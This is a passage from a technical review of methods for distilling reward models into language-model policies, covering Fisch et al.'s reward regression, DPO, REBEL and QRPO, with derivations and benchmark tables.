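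LatentRM's lead over the generative model and the separate-goals model is too small to treat as a real difference. The test used 200 prompts from each of five sources, so the margin of error is about 3 points, and each reward model was trained only once. There is stronger evidence that all the reward models that reason did better than the one that doesn't.

LatentRM can score a whole group of responses from one assessment, which avoids the 28 comparisons, but it still has to generate that assessment and run a second model to read it. Its scores would make better training targets for a small student than a judge's verdicts, because they show how far apart the responses are, but Lee, Bai and colleagues did not train such a student.

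## Distilling the reward into the policy: Fisch et al. and reward regression

The students described so far are scorers, which a developer has to run on every response the policy writes. Fisch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research omit the scorer and train the policy directly, by regression on scores the teacher gave in advance to a fixed set of responses.

### The implicit reward

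The method starts from the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This equation can also be solved for the reward, so any policy has an implicit reward, the one for which it would be the best policy. At $\beta = 1$, a response that the policy writes twice as often as the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.69 plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

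The constant $Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because it is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over everything the reference policy might write, and a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate that average. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

However, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other:

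$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}$$

A language model can compute every probability on the right in a single pass over the response. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the value of the right-hand side when the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi^*$. This is the policy's implicit score gap, and the distillation loss is the squared difference between it and the teacher's gap:

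$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\Delta_\theta\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the teacher's score and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and response pairs in the training data. RM-Distiller trains its scorer with the same loss, with the scorer's output in place of the policy's implicit reward. The pairs need no preference labels, and the order of the two responses doesn't matter.

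### One pair under distillation and DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the implicit reward, but fits it to preference labels alone. It trains the policy as one would train a reward model, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

Suppose the teacher scores one response 2 points above another, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy assigns both the same probability. The implicit reward gap is then the log of the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses.

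| Implicit gap | Probability ratio, better to worse | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.007 | 9 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.00005 | 64 |

Distillation settles at a ratio of about 7.4. If these were the only two possible responses, the policy would write the better one 88% of the time. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the ratio grows. Fisch and colleagues prove that the ratio is infinite for every pair at every global minimum if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Changing $\beta$ affects only how quickly training approaches this limit.

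The proof depends on each pair having a single label. If 100 people had judged the pair above and 88 had chosen the first response, the DPO loss would be lowest at a gap of about 2, as with distillation. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, and the policy has billions of parameters to fit them with. The teacher's score gap provides an estimate of how annotators would split, which would otherwise require many labels per pair.

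An infinite ratio also doesn't mean that the policy often writes the preferred response. The rejected response's probability must fall to zero, but the preferred one's only has to stay above it, so nearly all the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that draws each word independently. The preferred response is "the cat sat", the rejected one is "the dog sat", and all words start out equally likely. DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, and with enough training the policy writes "cat cat cat" almost every time. Distillation pushes the words in the same direction but stops at a finite target, which limits the drift without preventing it. At a target gap of 2, "cat cat cat" is already 7.4 times as likely as the preferred sentence.

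### What the theorem requires

The main theorem of Fisch et al. states that the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective, for any positive $\beta$. The exact solution satisfies the equation above for every pair, so its loss is zero. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so it has the same probability ratio between any two responses. Because probabilities sum to one, it is the same policy. The teacher's scores must be finite and deterministic, but they don't have to come from a Bradley–Terry model.

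The theorem also assumes that the training data cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt. Real datasets have only a few responses per prompt, so the loss determines the ratios between those responses' probabilities but not their total probability.

In the earlier four-response example, a policy can reach zero loss and still score much worse than the reference policy. The reference policy writes A, B and C 33% of the time each and D 1% of the time, and the teacher scores them 2, 1, −1 and −3. If the dataset contains only A and C, the score gap is 3, so at $\beta = 1$ the loss is zero for any policy that writes A about 20 times as often as C. One such policy writes D 95% of the time, A 4.8% and C 0.2%. Its mean teacher score is −2.76, compared with 0.63 for the reference policy.

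Training wouldn't normally lead there, because it starts from the reference policy and takes small steps. If the policy had one adjustable number per response, gradient descent would raise A and lower C by equal amounts and leave the other two unchanged. The result would be 78% A, 17% B, 4% C and 0.5% D, which is a good policy. In a neural network, though, the responses share parameters, so training on A and C also changes the probabilities of B and D, and the loss doesn't penalize changes in the wrong direction. According to Matrenok and colleagues, methods that train on differences often lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability goes to text outside the data.

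### Several reward models at once

A policy that reproduces a faulty teacher's scores inherits the faults. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version with a set of plausible reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, in which the policy has to do well under whichever model rates it lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

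Subtracting the reference policy's score means that a reward model can't affect the result by scoring everything higher or lower.

Their second theorem gives a rule for the solution, which is to take the best policy for each reward model and pick the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid only if the set of reward models also contains every average of its members, so with a handful of reward models the rule is an approximation. For example, suppose one reward model scores a response 1 point above the only alternative and another scores it 1 point below. Any change to the policy scores worse under one of the two, so the objective favours leaving the policy unchanged, whereas the rule picks one model's best policy.

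The loss used in training is

$$\min_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

On each batch, the policy fits the reward model it already matches best, and the second term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps it close to the reference policy. This term is a KL divergence with the reference policy as its first argument, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response the reference policy writes approaches zero. It would be infinite for the policy above that writes D 95% of the time, because that policy never writes B. The term therefore helps control unscored responses even with a single reward model. The cautious ensembles used in reinforcement learning instead get their caution from using the lowest score given to each response.

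### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference data in which they deliberately varied the bias toward longer summaries. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and used it to relabel every pair, treating its scores as the truth. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs that differed clearly in length. From the relabelled data they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary was the preferred one 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. A method that learns "shorter is better" from the 20% set will score poorly under the oracle.

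The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 XS. The baselines were DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes the ratio for every pair towards the same fixed value. The distilled policies learned from a reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs. For the ensemble version, the researchers trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time.

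Every method improved on the starting policy at every bias level. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distilled versions beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins, and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, and its lead over DPO and IPO was again statistically significant. Adding the KL term to DPO without a reward model gave no advantage over distillation, so the explicit reward model seems to matter more than the extra regularisation.

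The ensemble succeeded because, during training, the policy tended to match the reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the policy's own data. This worked because the researchers knew the data had a length bias and built reward models that varied in it. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run did not improve results.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences were small. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers.

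| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-reward distillation against starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single-reward distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

In a direct comparison, single-reward distillation and DPO tied exactly. The main benefit of distillation in these experiments is robustness to flawed preference data. The experiments don't test a large teacher, since the reward models started from the same model as the policies, and they include no policy trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

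### What scoring once saves

The policy trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 16 pairs, so it went through its 30,000 pairs about five times. The reward model scored 60,000 responses. An online method with the same number of steps and two new responses per prompt would generate and score 320,000 responses.

The gap widens when a developer has to search for good settings, because offline runs can reuse the same scores, which don't depend on the policy. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method. Seven online runs would need 2.24 million scores, 37 times the 60,000 needed for all seven offline runs. The offline runs also don't generate new responses.

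DPO takes even less compute, since it needs no reward model. Fisch and colleagues trained each policy on 32 TPU chips (Google's AI processors) and each reward model on 16, both at about 0.1 steps per second. By those figures, training one reward model adds about 15% to the chip time of a policy run, and training five adds about 75%. A developer who distils an existing reward model avoids this extra chip time.

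### REBEL: the same regression on fresh responses

The loss doesn't require a fixed dataset. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same squared loss online. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to match the score difference. The reference policy in the loss is the policy from the previous round.

This again requires scoring new responses, but it is still simpler than PPO. REBEL has no value model and no clipping, and with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy it ran faster than PPO and needed less memory. Gao, Chang and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries, always with a reward model the same size as the policy. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one.

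| Method | 1.4B policy | 2.8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO on human preference pairs | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO on fresh responses, binary labels from the reward model | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO and REBEL differ only in the loss, so REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points shows how much the policy gains from using the size of the score gap. REBEL also beat PPO by about 3 points with the same reward model. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, its lead over a published PPO result was only 0.5 points.

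*Beyond RLHF* (described below) repeats the comparison in a similar setup. PPO scores 72.0% and REBEL 71.0% with 2.8 billion parameters, and with 6.9 billion they score 82.0% and 82.5% respectively. Regression on fresh responses therefore seems to lose little or nothing compared with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, at least on summarisation.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a side effect of using the previous round's policy as the reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again. In the example with a score gap of 2, the probability ratio is 7.4 after one round, 55 after two and 403 after three, and the policy eventually collapses onto its highest-scoring response. They propose two remedies. One keeps the original reference policy in the loss, so the target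 ratio stays at 7.4 in every round. The other keeps the latest policy as the reference but subtracts part of the reward that policy has already absorbed.

In their chat experiment, which started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The version that subtracts absorbed reward rose steadily to 44.1%. This matches the prediction, but the test has only about 800 prompts and a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so the decline could be due to chance.

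### How much the scored responses have to cover

Two theoretical papers try to measure what a policy loses when the scored responses don't resemble the ones it should end up writing. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a different idea of the goal. It supposes that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ exists and that people prefer the responses it is more likely to write:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^*(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}$$

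In this formula, $\gamma$ sets how sharply preferences follow the probabilities. Fine-tuning then means learning the distribution $\pi^*$ instead of maximising a reward. The paper argues that this view gives no particular reason to use a squared loss on score gaps, since nothing in the preference model favours squared error over, say, absolute error. The natural choice is the soft-label loss, with the teacher's preference probability as the target and $\gamma$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability ratio as the logit. The paper calls this preference distillation.

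Preference distillation also removes the reference policy from the target and uses it only in a separate KL penalty. If the teacher's reward gap is 2 and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the target ratio between the probabilities of the better and worse responses is 7.4, regardless of the reference policy. The loss of Fisch et al. multiplies 7.4 by the reference policy's own ratio, so if the reference policy is a third as likely to write the better response as the worse one, the target is about 2.5.

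The paper proves that the error of preference distillation shrinks in proportion to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy's squared reward error on the ideal model's responses can exceed its squared reward error on the scored ones. It is small when the scored responses include everything the ideal model tends to write, but can be very large when they omit something it writes often.

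A KL-regularised reinforcement-learning objective with an added entropy term has a better guarantee in the same framework. Because the policy trains on its own responses, the coverage coefficient applies only to the reward model, which is easier to learn than a policy. This is a theoretical reason to expect regression on a fixed set of responses to perform somewhat worse, although the comparison is between upper bounds, not measured results.

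Kim, Yun and colleagues explain that after one round of training, the policy's new responses are closer to those of the target policy, so the next round's scores are more informative. In their analysis of preference labels, a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs a number of pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. If the learner samples new responses each round, poor coverage adds to the number of pairs needed only once per round, and the number of rounds grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They also show that reward scores make learning faster than binary labels do, because a score gap has no sampling noise, but the error can't fall below that of the reward model.

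In their chat experiment, REBEL rose from 32.0% on AlpacaEval to 33.9% after five passes over fixed data, and to 43.8% at its best with fresh responses. It had already reached 40.8%, three quarters of the full gain, after the first online round, in which every response came from the starting policy. In an ablation by Gao, Chang and colleagues with the same starting model, the first round scored the best and worst of five responses for every prompt in the dataset. That raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 48.3%. A second round on fresh responses added only 1.7 points, while the Arena Hard score fell from 34.5% to 30.4%. They suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

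A developer who wants to score only once should therefore score the starting policy's own responses. Further rounds of scoring help less reliably, and each requires additional teacher calls, as RoboAlign-R1's refreshes do.

### Later comparisons with DPO

Later work has not consistently reproduced the advantage over DPO that Fisch and colleagues found. The table gives win rates and pass rates from that work. AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and the soft-label column gives preference distillation results.

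| Experiment | Starting policy | Squared loss on score gaps | Soft labels | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Chang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0, one round | 22.9 | 48.3 | – | 44.9 |
| Gao, Chang and colleagues, Arena Hard, one round | 22.3 | 34.5 | – | 34.0 |
| *Beyond RLHF*, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 44.7 |
| *Beyond RLHF*, Arena Hard | 26.8 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| Kim, Yun and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0, fixed data | 32.0 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 41.3 |
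| Kim, Yun and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0, fresh responses | 32.0 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Matrenok and colleagues, LeetCode programming problems | 20.9 | 26.1 | – | 30.2 |

The six chat rows all use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same reward model (ArmoRM) and the same prompt collection (UltraFeedback), but the starting policy's AlpacaEval score ranges from 22.9 to 32.0, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The cleanest of these is the one-round comparison by Gao, Chang and colleagues, in which both methods trained on identical responses. The method that used score gaps did better on AlpacaEval, with practically no difference on Arena Hard. Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda also report better results with score gaps in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*. In their offline runs on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL reached twice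 DPO's reward margin, though a margin is weaker evidence than a comparison of answers.

The scale of the teacher's scores probably explains some of the disagreement. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, whereas regression needs a $\beta$ that suits the teacher's scale. Kim, Yun and colleagues set $\beta$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ in different rounds of REBEL, and multiplied the score gaps by 100 to make soft labels. A poorly chosen $\beta$ leaves the policy almost unchanged or pushes it too far, so regression can do worse than DPO even though DPO is cruder.

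Matrenok and colleagues avoid both the scale problem and the freedom left by training on differences. Their method, QRPO, has the reference policy write extra responses to each prompt before training, and the teacher scores them. The reward for a training response is then the share of those reference responses that score no higher than it does. For the reference policy's own responses, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the teacher's scale, so the normalising constant is known exactly:

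$$Z = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

Every response then has its own target probability, so the loss doesn't need pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that beats all the reference responses should become 10 times as likely as it was, one at the 90th percentile 3.7 times as likely, and one at the median about 7% as likely. The policy can no longer satisfy the loss by lowering the probabilities of two responses together.

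On LeetCode, where the reward is the share of test cases a program passes, QRPO raised the average reward from 20.9% to 32.7%, ahead of DPO and REBEL. It also did best on chat benchmarks, in a comparison covering more than 200 training settings per method. QRPO and REBEL showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant designed to correct for length.

QRPO needs more teacher calls than the method of Fisch and colleagues, and its results improve with more reference responses, but all the scoring still takes place before training. It also discards the size of the teacher's score gaps, so a response that narrowly beats every reference response gets the same reward as one that is far better.
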